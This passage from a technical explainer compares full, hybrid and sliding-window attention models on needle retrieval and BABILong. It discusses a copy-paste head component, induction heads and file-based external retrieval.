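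|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7 | 54.8 | 33.6 | 39.6 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Hybrid | 58.2 | 83.6 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 27.7 | 32.9 |
| Sliding window | 14.3 | 99.4 | 7.9 | 29.2 | 13.8 | 16.1 |

Text length is one possible reason the model with the most restricted attention became the best at finding needles. The models had trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens, but the needle scores average over texts of up to 64,000. A layer with a 256-token window never reads more than 256 tokens at once, while a full-attention layer has to handle far more tokens than it did in training. With the copy-paste head, though, the full-attention model still predicted ordinary documents well at 16,000 tokens, so any failure caused by length would have to start at longer lengths or affect needles in particular. Because the scores mix lengths the models trained on with longer ones, the gap between 54.8 and 99.4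 does not show that full attention interferes with copying at the trained lengths.

The component also did some of the work of ordinary heads. On a short repeated sequence of random tokens, the models with the component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the others, and still copied better. Better access to the text accounts for only part of the benefit. When the researchers stopped the training signal from flowing through the component into the rest of the network, most of the improvement disappeared. They argue that the ordinary output layer loses most of that signal, and that the component gives the signal a second path.

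### Does retrieval need attention heads?

A standard attention head is evidently not necessary for copying a token. In the sliding-window model, no standard head can read a needle thousands of tokens back, yet the model still reproduces it. But the copy-paste head is also a form of attention. It compares a query with a key for every earlier position, and its memory grows with the text, although it stores one vector per token instead of a key and a value in every layer. None of these experiments found a fixed-size state that could do the same job, and the counting argument rules out such a state for long enough random text.

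Ordinary heads write what they retrieve into the residual stream, where later layers can combine it with other information before the model produces a token. The copy-paste head affects only the next-token probabilities, so the model can use a retrieved fact in further computation only after outputting it. This may be why the sliding-window model with near-perfect needle scores reached only 16.1 on BABILong, compared with 26.4 for the plain full-attention model.

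Retrieval can also happen outside the network. Belcak and colleagues kept long documents in files, gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol commands for reading parts of them, and regularly replaced the growing history with a shorter version. Accuracy fell little or not at all across a broad range of tasks. In this setup, the commands are used to search the long documents, and the attention heads only have to find the answer within a short context.
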